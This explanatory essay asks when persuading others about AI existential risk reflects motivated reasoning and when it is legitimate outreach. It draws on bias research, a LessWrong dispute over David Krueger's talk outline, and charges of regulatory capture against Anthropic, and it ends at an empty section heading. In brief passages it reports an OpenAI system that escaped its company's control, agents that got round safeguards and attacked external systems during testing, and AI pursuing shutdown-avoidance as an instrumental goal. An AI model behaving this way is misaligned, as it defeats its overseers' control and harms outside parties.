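# Persuading others about AI risk: when it is motivated reasoning and when it is legitimate outreach

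## What is motivated reasoning, and how does it differ from advocacy?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In one common version of the worry, developers build systems more capable than any human organisation before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. People who take this risk seriously usually want others to take it seriously too, because the proposed remedies, such as safety research and regulation, need money and votes from people who have never studied the question. So they write explainers and give talks, and some lobby legislators.

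Critics often see efforts to persuade others about AI risk as a sign of motivated reasoning. They say that someone who spends her time working out how to convince others has stopped asking whether the claim is true. The usual reply is that forming a belief and spreading it are separate activities, so a person's outreach is weak evidence of how she came to her view. Both arguments depend on the concept of motivated reasoning, which has a narrower meaning in psychology than it usually has in these debates.

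### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the memories and methods she considers most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses those most likely to produce it. Psychologists usually reserve the term motivated reasoning (also called motivated cognition) for cases where the directional goal dominates, mostly without the thinker noticing.

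On this account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias enters earlier, when they search for evidence. In experiments that Kunda ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, participants who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more examples of their own introverted behaviour, and did so faster. But extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised, so the facts limited how far participants' wishes could change their view of themselves. Because the thinker sees only the finished case, and it looks reasonable, she thinks she is being objective.

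Accuracy goals do not guarantee accuracy. They make people work harder, which helps only if the harder method is also a better one. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their predictions to others gave more weight than usual to irrelevant information, apparently because they thought so carefully about all the information they had.

People can have a directional goal when reasoning about AI risk even though hardly anybody wants extinction, because they may want other things that affect what they would like to believe. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who previously studied the neuroscience of bias, lists some candidates, including looking forward to a bright future, attachment to a theory or a group, and seeing oneself as farsighted enough to face the possibility of doom. These motives can bias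 people in opposite directions, and the essay gives no estimate of which effect is stronger. The list fits one of the better-supported ideas about when motivated reasoning occurs. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the research and took relevance to a person's self-concept as the most promising general predictor, though they noted that some experiments find the bias in abstract tasks where the self plays no obvious part. A doubter who has built a reputation on calling the risk hype has as much of their self-concept at stake as a campaigner does.

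### Confirmation bias, lying and advocacy

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, rate and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Motivated reasoning can cause it, but so can prior belief alone. A reader who has seen forty good papers supporting a conclusion will suspect the forty-first if it contradicts them, even if she has no preference about which conclusion is true.

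Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what he says. Experimenters can partly separate the two by paying for correct answers, since someone who only professes a belief should drop it once it costs him money. In earlier experiments with published statistics and debunked headlines, payment often reduced partisan bias considerably, so some of that bias was probably insincere. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) tested 1,344 Americans on claims they were unlikely to have seen before, and payment did little to reduce the partisan bias. Claims about future AI are also unfamiliar and hard to check, which is some reason to presume that people who get them wrong are sincere.

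Advocacy is speech or action meant to move an audience to a conclusion or policy fixed in advance. A barrister, for example, picks favourable evidence on purpose and knows what she has left out. Researchers reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for a bias the thinker doesn't intend, although people sometimes use it for this deliberate selection too. Outreach is broader than advocacy. It means bringing a subject, and the case for it, to people who have not studied it, and it becomes advocacy when the speaker has already decided what the audience should conclude.

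Motivated reasoning is a way of forming or keeping a belief, while advocacy is trying to persuade others of one. A person can reach a belief through careful inquiry and then advocate for it, or engage in motivated reasoning without ever trying to persuade anyone.

### How large is the effect?

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The researchers took arguments from real campaign groups and political parties, edited them to similar complexity, and repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside. Each participant rated four arguments for a policy and four against while a computer timed their reading. On average, people spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed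 statistical significance. Those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25 to 50 percent more time.

In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. They listed far more thoughts about the unwelcome arguments, and almost all of these thoughts were attacks. They largely did not challenge the welcome arguments.

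Taber and Lodge also had people choose eight arguments to read from a board of sixteen that showed only each argument's source. The more politically knowledgeable participants picked like-minded sources 70 to 75 percent of the time, even though the instructions asked them to read even-handedly so that they could explain the issue to other students. In the rating task, where everyone read a balanced set of arguments, the participants with the most lopsided ratings ended with more extreme attitudes than they started with, while the even-handed raters did not.

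That comparison is limited evidence that knowledge makes people more biased, because its groups were small, with roughly 17 to 24 people in each when the researchers analysed the ratings by issue. Later findings conflict on whether reasoning skill reduces the bias or helps people find better excuses for it, so it is safer to assume that specialists in AI risk are not immune.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, also covers how people choose what to read. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* gives its average odds ratio as 1.92, or close to two agreeable items chosen for every disagreeable one. That is a substantial preference, but Hutmacher and colleagues stress how much the results vary from study to study and point out that this kind of evidence is ambiguous anyway. People also read the other side to monitor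 it or prepare a rebuttal, so reading opponents' work is weaker evidence of an open mind than it seems.

Bias in rating evidence is smaller. The same AI-risk essay estimates it at 8 to 16 percent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and argues that small biases multiply as a person selects, evaluates and then remembers evidence. If each stage added 10 percent, three stages would add about 33 percent. That's a reasonable worry about long chains of argument, which are common in the AI debate, but the multiplication is the essay's estimate and nobody has measured it directly. The memory stage may add little, because memory bias is small on average and inconsistent between studies.

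Taber and Lodge measured their participants' attitudes rather than assigning them. A student who favours gun control wants the arguments for it to be good, but she already holds beliefs that make them look good. Her harsh treatment of opposing arguments could come from the wish or from the beliefs, and the data would look the same either way.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, separated motive from prior knowledge by assigning the motive at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's news article *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that randomly placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, for example that Spain has produced more Nobel laureates than Greece. The researchers measured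 how well people told true statements from false ones separately from how much convincing they needed before answering "true". Across two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people needed less convincing when a statement flattered their own team, even though the groups did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

This is good evidence that a motive can bias judgment independently of prior belief. It doesn't tell us how much of the bias in committed people comes from motive, and belonging to a team for a few minutes is very different from having a career. However, in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2026) ran several tests and found motivated processing of political information only when they gave people a side to argue.

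Experiments alone cannot settle whether it is irrational to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two positions. One holds that a person with good reasons for her views should expect opposing arguments to contain flaws, and does well to look for them. The other holds that the quality of evidence has nothing to do with whether one likes it. Their objection to the first position seems right as far as it goes: extra scrutiny is justified only if the person formed her existing view properly. If she formed it by choosing sources that told her what she wanted to hear, extra scrutiny makes her less likely to correct her mistake.

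### The bottom line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk and rationality, uses a parable in his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* to contrast arguing for a predetermined conclusion with inquiry. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Various signs give unreliable evidence about which one. A blue stamp, for instance, is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a blank sheet that box B therefore contains the diamond, then fills the space above with the signs that favour B. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes and weighs them, then writes at the bottom of her sheet that there is an 85 percent chance the diamond is in box B.

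The two last lines nearly agree, but they have different causes. The arguer would have written "box B" wherever the diamond was, so he is exactly as likely to write it when the diamond is there as when it isn't, and his conclusion carries no information about the boxes. If the inquirer picks the right box 85 percent of the time, wherever the diamond is, she is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely to name box B when the diamond is there as when it isn't. Because the arguer wrote his last line first, the arguments he adds above it can't make it any more likely to be true, however ingenious they are.

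Experiments give some support to the emphasis on order. Philip Tetlock, in work that Kunda reviewed, found that telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Little and Nunnari assigned people a side to argue, and the assignment shifted their beliefs more when they learned it before the information than after.

Taken too literally, though, the parable would condemn almost everybody, because most people, including scientists, begin an inquiry with a hunch. A hunch does no harm as long as evidence can still overturn it. But even a conclusion that somebody reached honestly can later become one that no evidence would change. The useful test is whether different evidence would have led, or would still lead, to a different conclusion.

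### Three points where a motive can act

Motivated reasoning happens when a motive affects how a person forms a belief, so the belief follows what they want to be true instead of what is true.

A motive can also influence what a person chooses to investigate. Someone may study AI risk because it frightens her, much as a doctor may go into oncology after a death in the family. Choosing a question for this reason leaves the answer open. The problem starts when the motive also influences which sources she reads, as it did for the students using Taber and Lodge's information board. A person who reads six papers from one side and two from the other can weigh all eight fairly and still reach a biased conclusion, unless she corrects for how she chose them.

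Finally, a motive can influence what she chooses to tell others. Any speaker with forty minutes leaves out nearly everything she knows. Her selection changes the audience's evidence but not her own, though arguing a case may also affect what she believes. The critics infer how a person formed her belief from what she tells others, and that inference needs support.

Suppose Ines and Graham give the same talk, which concludes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is high enough to justify regulation. Ines used to think the worry was overblown. She spent a year studying the question, wrote down at the start what would make her more or less worried, read the sceptics, and gave up one argument she liked because it rested on an assumption she couldn't defend. Graham joined a campaign group because he wanted to belong to it. He accepted the conclusion in his first week and has read the critics only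 to prepare for the audience's questions.

Both are advocates that evening. They present the same evidence, so any mistake is in both talks, and Graham's reasons for joining don't make the claims false. But Ines's conviction is better evidence than Graham's, because she would have given a different talk, or none, if the evidence had pointed the other way, while he would have given this one. A listener could learn little about this difference from the talk itself and would have to know about the year before it. If Graham had joined because he trusted his friends' judgment, he would be deferring to them rather than engaging in motivated reasoning, and his conclusion would be as reliable as theirs. The same applies to two people who give the same talk arguing that the danger is hype.

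Ines could still fall into motivated reasoning after her year of inquiry. If a new paper undercuts slide six after she has given the talk thirty times, she will probably look hard for a flaw in it, and she may be right to. She could also ask herself whether she would have looked as hard for flaws in a paper that supported her claim.

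## Does planning how to convince people show that one has stopped inquiring?

In 2019 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, ran a session at an unconference, a meeting where attendees propose the sessions. He wanted to make the case to other researchers that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. He then posted his outline on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, under the title *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). A commenter told him to notice his motivated cognition.

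### The post

Krueger estimated that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing AI risk with machine learning researchers during his master's degree and doctorate. He thought that those who rejected the risk mostly did so for some mixture of three reasons: they misunderstood the key claims (for example, by assuming that the case depends on advanced AI arriving soon), they didn't know the arguments, or they had a different philosophy that made them unwilling to reason about the question with probabilities or led them to give little weight to future lives. He suspected that many also didn't realise how many of their colleagues were worried.

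His outline had three claims:

1. Building advanced AI makes human extinction more likely, and by a "non-trivial" amount, for which he gave 1 percent as an example.
2. Reducing that risk requires progress on how to build safe systems, on how to be justifiably confident that they are safe, and on how to stop people from building unsafe ones.
3. This work is an ethical priority, because it would have a high impact, few people do it, and it is difficult but possible.

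He gave three reasons for the first claim. One was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises hard for it. Another was that a system with almost any goal has reason to pursue instrumental goals such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He also expected that trade-offs between safety and performance would tempt developers to give up some safety.

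About thirty people had expressed interest in the session, and three came. They found the first claim the least convincing. Krueger wrote that he found it compelling and intuitive but struggled to convince others quickly, partly because he had no highly plausible concrete scenario. The phrase "ethical priority" also alarmed people, until he explained that he meant it in the same sense as combating climate change. He asked readers to tell him what he had done right and wrong in the outline.

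### The charge

The commenter, shminux, first objected to the 1 percent figure. He wrote that even the best forecasters probably cannot tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, and that other people cannot reliably tell 1 percent from 0.00001 percent or from 10 percent.

He was right that such numbers are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred independent events a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. That result had about a 37 percent chance if 1 percent was right, and about a 90 percent chance if the true figure was 0.1 percent. A hundred forecasts therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and nobody has a hundred comparable forecasts about human extinction. But the same difficulty counts against the colleagues Krueger described, who put the chance of an AI takeover at barely above zero. Someone who can't tell 1 percent from 0.00001 percent can't justifiably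 be sure it is 0.00001 percent. Krueger answered that he had meant at least 1 percent, and only as an illustration of "non-trivial".

Shminux then made the accusation. Krueger, he wrote, was not trying to find out whether his views were justified, only how to convince "those ignorant others" that they were correct. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. Krueger's post asks how to convince other researchers of his views.
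2. The post does not ask whether those views are justified.
3. Someone who writes such a post has stopped asking whether he is right.
4. Someone who stops asking whether he is right, and goes on persuading others, believes what he does because he wants to.
5. So Krueger is engaged in motivated cognition.

Shminux stated the two premises about the post and the conclusion. He needs something like the other two premises to connect them, and both are doubtful. People write about one thing at a time. A doctor can write a leaflet on how to talk to parents about vaccines without discussing whether vaccines work, and nobody infers that she never asked. She may in fact have stopped asking, because the trials satisfied her. AI risk is much less settled, so a researcher has less excuse for closing the question. But he might close it too early because he is overconfident, in a hurry or trusting the wrong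 people, rather than because he wants to believe the answer.

In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect people's perception of facts, sets a higher standard for this sort of diagnosis. He treats motivated cognition as a description of a process, so anyone using it to explain a person's belief has to say at least what goal directed the person's thinking and how that goal produced the belief. Shminux's comment identifies neither. One could suggest plausible motives, such as Krueger's investment in a field he hoped to work in, but equally plausible ones would apply to a machine learning researcher who would rather not think that the field is dangerous.

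### The reply

Another reader called the accusation unfair, arguing that doing outreach, or discussing how to do it, is "not particularly related to motivated cognition". The reader added that shminux did not know how much time Krueger had spent considering whether his views were justified, since nobody can put a life story into an 800-word post.

This reader's last reason was that some opponents have never thought about the subject and hold opinions that wouldn't survive five seconds of careful thought. In the reader's view, one should listen to them politely, but one is unlikely to learn anything new about the subject from them, let alone change one's mind. The reader supported seeking out opponents who have thought about it for a long time and thinking hard about what they say, but said Krueger's post wasn't about that.

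Krueger himself replied that he wanted to identify a small set of beliefs to focus discussions on, and to work out how to argue for them "quickly, clearly, persuasively, and honestly".

He began this answer with "No", but he conceded most of what shminux had said about the post, because working out how to make a case persuasively is working out how to convince people. He added a requirement of honesty, which rules out some ways of convincing them. Honesty protects the audience from claims the speaker thinks are false, but it has little bearing on the charge, because motivated reasoners can be perfectly honest.

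### How far the post should raise suspicion

The exchange leaves open how strong a piece of evidence the post is, and a rough calculation helps. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that a given believer in AI risk is a motivated reasoner. Suppose also that a motivated reasoner has a 0.30 probability of writing a post like Krueger's, and a careful inquirer has a 0.25 probability. After seeing the post, the observer should think

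P(motivated | post) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.275 ≈ 0.55.

The suspicion rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent. An observer who started at 20 percent would end at about 23 percent. On these numbers, anyone who is nearly certain after reading the post that Krueger is a motivated reasoner was either nearly certain beforehand or has other evidence.

A critic can reply that the two probabilities are too close together. If careful inquirers wrote such posts only a tenth of the time, the same observer would go from 50 percent to 75 percent. So the dispute is about how often careful people plan their persuasion, and there is good reason to think they do it often. Anyone who concludes that a disaster is likely enough to matter, and that preventing it takes other people's help, has to work out how to tell them, however she reached that conclusion. The two probabilities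 probably differ somewhat, since a careful person is more likely to put her own doubts into the post, but it's hard to see why they would differ by much.

With the original numbers, an observer who learned that a believer had never written such a post should lower his suspicion only from 50 percent to about 48. A critic who thinks outreach is damning has to think silence is more reassuring than that. But a researcher who thought AI might kill everyone and never tried to tell her colleagues would not seem like a good example of clear thinking.

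Other kinds of writing are probably better evidence. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, for example, lists selected counterarguments alongside the arguments and asks readers to vote on how convincing they are. Someone defending a conclusion has less reason to publish a page like that than a talk outline, so the page should lower an observer's suspicion more than Krueger's outline raises it. The page isn't conclusive, because a person who wants a particular answer can select weak counterarguments.

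### What the reply leaves unproved

The other reader was right that shminux couldn't know how much inquiry came before the post, but that reader couldn't know either. Not knowing is a reason to leave one's estimate roughly where it was, though it doesn't show that Krueger's belief was well formed. Many hours of inquiry wouldn't show that either, unless something in those hours could have changed his mind. Graham, the campaigner in the earlier example, could have spent years on the subject and still read the critics only to prepare for questions.

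The point about uninformed opponents assumes, as the reader openly stated, that "we've already deeply engaged with both sides of the issue". Shminux doubted this. A motivated reasoner would also believe that he had looked at both sides, and would easily conclude that the people who disagreed with him hadn't thought about the issue.

Two possible defences of Krueger are also in tension. The first is that his view had faced a lot of criticism, because he had spent 100 to 400 hours talking to machine learning researchers, many of whom disagreed with him. The second is that he had no need to treat those conversations as a test, because a person learns little from opponents who have never considered the subject. The conversations are weak evidence that his view survived serious objections to the extent that the researchers were uninformed about AI risk, but to the extent that they were informed,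 he should have been open to learning from them. Some were probably both, since a researcher who has never read an argument about extinction may still know a great deal about how learning systems behave.

Outreach and motivated cognition are different activities, and the claim that they aren't particularly related is correct if that is all it means. If it also means that one doesn't affect the other, it is a factual claim that the reader gave no evidence for. Someone who has made the same case for hundreds of hours may have become more convinced of it by doing so.

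Shminux, under the name Shmi, has raised a similar objection to an exercise for people choosing what to work on. The exercise tells them to spend an hour writing out their case for why AI safety is the most important problem. In a comment collected in *All of Shmi's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, he objected that "whether" has to come before "why", or the writer ends up like the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's parable. The objection fits better here because the writer is forming her own belief, so it can't be answered by saying that outreach is a different activity from inquiry.

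The person who replied to him had a better answer, which was that the instructions also tell the writer to list every counterargument she can think of and then repeat the process. He was told that clever arguers don't usually play devil's advocate against themselves. That's mostly fair, though a good barrister also writes out the other side's arguments, because she has to answer them in court. Listing counterarguments makes the exercise a real inquiry only if the writer would drop her conclusion when the counterarguments turned out to be better.

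"Notice your motivated cognition" is reasonable advice. Asking oneself again whether a belief is justified takes a few minutes, and anyone who has defended one for years should do it now and then. But shminux had far too little evidence to conclude that Krueger's reasoning was motivated.

### Evidence about Krueger himself

The details of his post are better evidence of whether he had stopped inquiring than the fact that he wrote it. He called his session a case for AI as an existential risk "and a call for discussion and debate", and he planned to speak for a few minutes before opening the floor to objections, which is some evidence of openness. But in his advertisement he asked whether the concerns were well-founded and immediately answered that he believed they were, so he was inviting people to argue with a position he had already taken.

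His request for feedback is ambiguous in the same way. He asked what the outline did right and wrong, which could cover whether its claims are true as well as how to present them. When one commenter suggested dividing up the argument differently, he welcomed the idea and said he mainly wanted colleagues to understand how people in AI safety think and to "really think about the problem and engage with it". That aim is more open than getting colleagues to agree with him, because they could do all of this and still disagree.

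The most worrying detail is his list of reasons why researchers reject the risk, which contains misunderstanding, ignorance and different philosophical starting points, but no good objections. He did write "mostly", and he may have been right about most of the people he had met. Still, one would expect someone who spent at least a hundred hours in these conversations, and treated them partly as a test of his own view, to mention an argument that had given him pause.

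He treated the missing scenario similarly. The three attendees wanted to know how an AI would get out of control, and he concluded that his presentation needed more work. He didn't say whether the gap had lowered his own confidence. It needn't have done so by much, since one can reasonably expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. But being unable to describe any plausible route to a disaster is at least a small reason to doubt that it will happen. Another commenter thought that working out concrete scenarios should be a major priority, because it would help both to interest other researchers and to understand the problem. If that's right, planning how to convince people can be a way of inquiring, because it shows the speaker where his argument is weak.

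Krueger also reported that he had recently been stressing how unpredictable the future is and hardly mentioning his own estimates of the risk, "with good results". He may have done this out of modesty, or to avoid the kind of quarrel over numbers that shminux started. A less flattering possibility is that he was leaving out the part of his view that people could most easily dispute. But he told the forum's readers he was doing it, which someone trying to hide something would be less likely to do.

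His remarks in other threads from around that time are also mixed. In *David Krueger's Comments*, another Alignment Forum page, he discusses the thesis that AI systems become more rational and agent-like without limit as their capabilities grow, which would support the case for AI risk. He said that nobody had specified the thesis well enough for people to agree or disagree with it. Someone who accepted every argument for his own side wouldn't have said that. But he also said that an AI wouldn't need to be very rational to endanger humanity, so his conclusion didn't depend on the thesis. That could be because he had several independent reasons for the conclusion, or because he had settled on it before weighing the arguments.

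Krueger has since become an open campaigner. In a later post about an OpenAI system that had escaped the company's control, he urged readers to demand that OpenAI show the system hadn't left a copy of itself running elsewhere. His campaigning is almost no evidence of how he formed his view in 2019, since a careful inquirer who concluded that the danger was serious might well have done the same.

In the same collection of comments, he describes colleagues who dismissed one worried expert after another. They called Stuart Russell out of touch because he belonged to an older school of AI, thought everyone at OpenAI was crazy for expecting human-level AI within five years, and assumed anyone at DeepMind was either marketing a story or had fallen for one. If he reported them accurately, these doubters had a reason to discount almost any expert who disagreed with them, which looks more like motivated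 reasoning than anything in his outline does. He responded that somebody should compile quotations from leading deep learning researchers, who had all said things that could support the case. Such a compilation would have helped win those arguments, but it would have done little to show what the researchers thought unless it also included what they had said against the case.

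## When does a person's motive count against their argument?

Some of the colleagues Krueger described dismissed warnings about AI because of where the people giving them worked. Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, made a more careful argument of the same kind in her 2019 LessWrong essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people who work on AI have incentives to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, will arrive soon. She concluded that readers should expect published forecasts, or "timelines", to be too early.

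### The AI Timelines Scam

One incentive was money. A project looks more valuable if people expect it to succeed soon, so its leader has a reason to promise that it will. Taylor's example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later put about 1.3 billion euros into his Human Brain Project, which never produced the simulation.

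Fear of rivals can have a similar effect. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American officials argued for building more missiles by wrongly claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead. Taylor thought that warning of a careless competitor building AGI first gives people a similar argument for funding, and an excuse for keeping their plans private.

Taylor also looked at how the field treats its critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods would not produce general intelligence. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to share his view that deep learning needed help with reasoning. Several researchers replied by complaining about Marcus's manner or his claim to have said it first. Taylor took these replies as a sign that the field was protecting itself.

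Commenters read the evidence differently. One thought researchers were annoyed with Marcus for implying that anybody seriously believed AGI was near. Another listed statements by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far off, and added that many researchers feared losing funding and credibility if the hype collapsed. If so, wanting funding can lead researchers to forecast AGI later as well as earlier.

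Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected that the word "scam" suggests deliberate fraud, whereas Taylor was mostly describing honest people with unconscious biases. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she probably had some bias, like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious the investment fraudster Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. Her reply is a good reason to study the incentives without guessing at anyone's state of mind, but it does little to justify the word "scam", which most readers will take as such a guess.

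Alexander's more important objection was that Taylor had counted motives on only one side. He compared her essay to one that calls the Democratic Party a scam because family ties and campaign advertising bias people towards it, without asking whether they also bias people towards the Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards late timelines. If so, readers should learn nothing from hers, because a list of motives for early forecasts is evidence of an overall bias only if it would be harder to compile without that bias. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least measure the pressure in both directions.

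Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay on the other side without lying. She pointed out that a judge doesn't throw out a case because somebody could argue the opposite, and that some cases turn out to be stronger than others. She accepted that there was also some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including later timelines. Her answer is fair, except that Taylor's readers, unlike a judge deciding a case, had heard only one side.

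Alexander had also said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, so business incentives had little to do with them. Sarah Constantin, another blogger, replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a technology extremely dangerous. Think tanks and universities provide expertise, and people want expert guidance on a technology with great opportunities and great risks. She added that the risks could still be real. It's doubtful that a think tank gains more from alarm than a company can gain from hype, but she was right that people at nonprofits have incentives too.

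Taylor also wrote that she would have published a substantially different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for near-term AGI had merit. So she was explaining why people hold a belief she had already judged to be poorly supported, and she left the technical case for that judgment largely to Marcus. Her explanation would have been of little use to a reader who rated the technical arguments more highly. Six years later, one commenter who had been sceptical of the hype wrote that AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. The commenter was conceding a point about how useful AI would become, which doesn't show that any particular date for AGI was correct. But on that point, people with an obvious financial motive were closer to the truth than someone who had doubted them.

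### Motives on each side

In the wider argument about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, critics have alleged a motive for almost every position.

The most common accusation is about money. People who study AI risk for a living would lose their jobs if the risk went away, and people who build or invest in AI would lose far more if governments stopped it. Both accusations came up after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book whose title is its thesis. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, published a reply (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), and readers argued about who had the greater financial stake. One thought the motive was arguably stronger for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their experience at their nonprofit would be useless in any other job. Another answered that an AI company would value either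 man's knowledge at over a million dollars a year, and his endorsement at billions. Neither reader had evidence from actual job offers, but if the second was right, money gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to stop warning people.

Status and group loyalty can also influence people on either side. Some critics suspect AI researchers of warning about their own work to make it sound important, while others suspect doubters of wanting to look hard-headed. *Why smart people make weak arguments*, an essay on opposition to AI more generally, argues that being anti-AI can signal moral seriousness to one's friends. It also says that adopting criticisms from people in one's network is natural and probably rational, so the fact that a group shares an opinion is poor evidence that its members are engaged in motivated reasoning.

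Fear and hope are harder to assign to a side. Someone who dislikes change may welcome a reason to stop AI, while someone frightened of extinction may look for a reason to reject it. Many people who expect a disaster are also enthusiastic about technology and believe that a safe AGI could save them and their families from disease. One of them, an alignment researcher, described a huge temptation to overrate the arguments for safety so that he could finally say "let's build it!" He thought that people's motives on this issue favour optimism on average. This is one man's introspection, and nobody has measured the effect, but it shows that a pessimist may want his own conclusion to be wrong.

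### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI. He borrowed economists' account of Prohibition in the United States, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers made money from it. In his view, some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists, but the bootleggers usually win, and they want a cartel. He added that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger.

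Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he also argued on the merits that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it isn't alive, and that it therefore has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. His firm's investments in AI companies don't weaken this argument. The argument is weak because a system can act against its owners' wishes without being alive. *The AI safety debate*, in The Indian Express, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found ways around safeguards and attacked external systems during testing. This is far from killing everyone, but it shows that people don't always control the software they own.

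David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. As Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

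Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article very hostile to Anthropic, quotes Sacks as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them to a level that no evidence supported. He then suggested an agenda as the reason. So he disagreed with Anthropic about how large the risks are, and he needed to show that they were being exaggerated before he could use a motive to explain the exaggeration.

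Some later critics have cited the same motive more carefully. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejected President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both could accept everything Amodei believed about the danger, because a company's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules whether or not the danger is real.

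Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the cruder accusation that the warnings are a scheme to make money. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. He showed that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also listed people who had given up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and wouldn't sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him two million dollars in equity.

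Alexander's survey evidence is the right kind, because it helps test whether people with the motive are more likely to hold the belief. If company profits had produced the worry, researchers without a stake in those companies should worry less than employees do. Constantin's point complicates the comparison, because professors may also benefit from alarm, though few of them benefit from shutting out Anthropic's rivals. A bigger problem is that Alexander gives no matching survey figure for company employees.

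Amodei's remarks in 2013 show that Anthropic's interests didn't cause his original worry, but those interests could still influence which remedies he prefers. In November 2026 he proposed rules including safety tests that could block a model's release and a possible 60-to-90-day wait before companies use a powerful new model to build its successor. Those rules would also slow Anthropic down, though a rich company can afford a delay better than a startup can. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The delay is some evidence that he means what he says, and it would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how much it cost Anthropic.

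Alexander also mentions, in brackets, that LeCun isn't worried and runs a three-billion-dollar AI company. The remark invites readers to discount LeCun for the kind of reason that Alexander rejects in Amodei's case. But LeCun was already telling audiences by 2019 that truly intelligent machines were very far off, years before he founded that company, so the test that helps Amodei helps him too. (He was working for Facebook at the time, so he wasn't free of commercial interests either.)

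### The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

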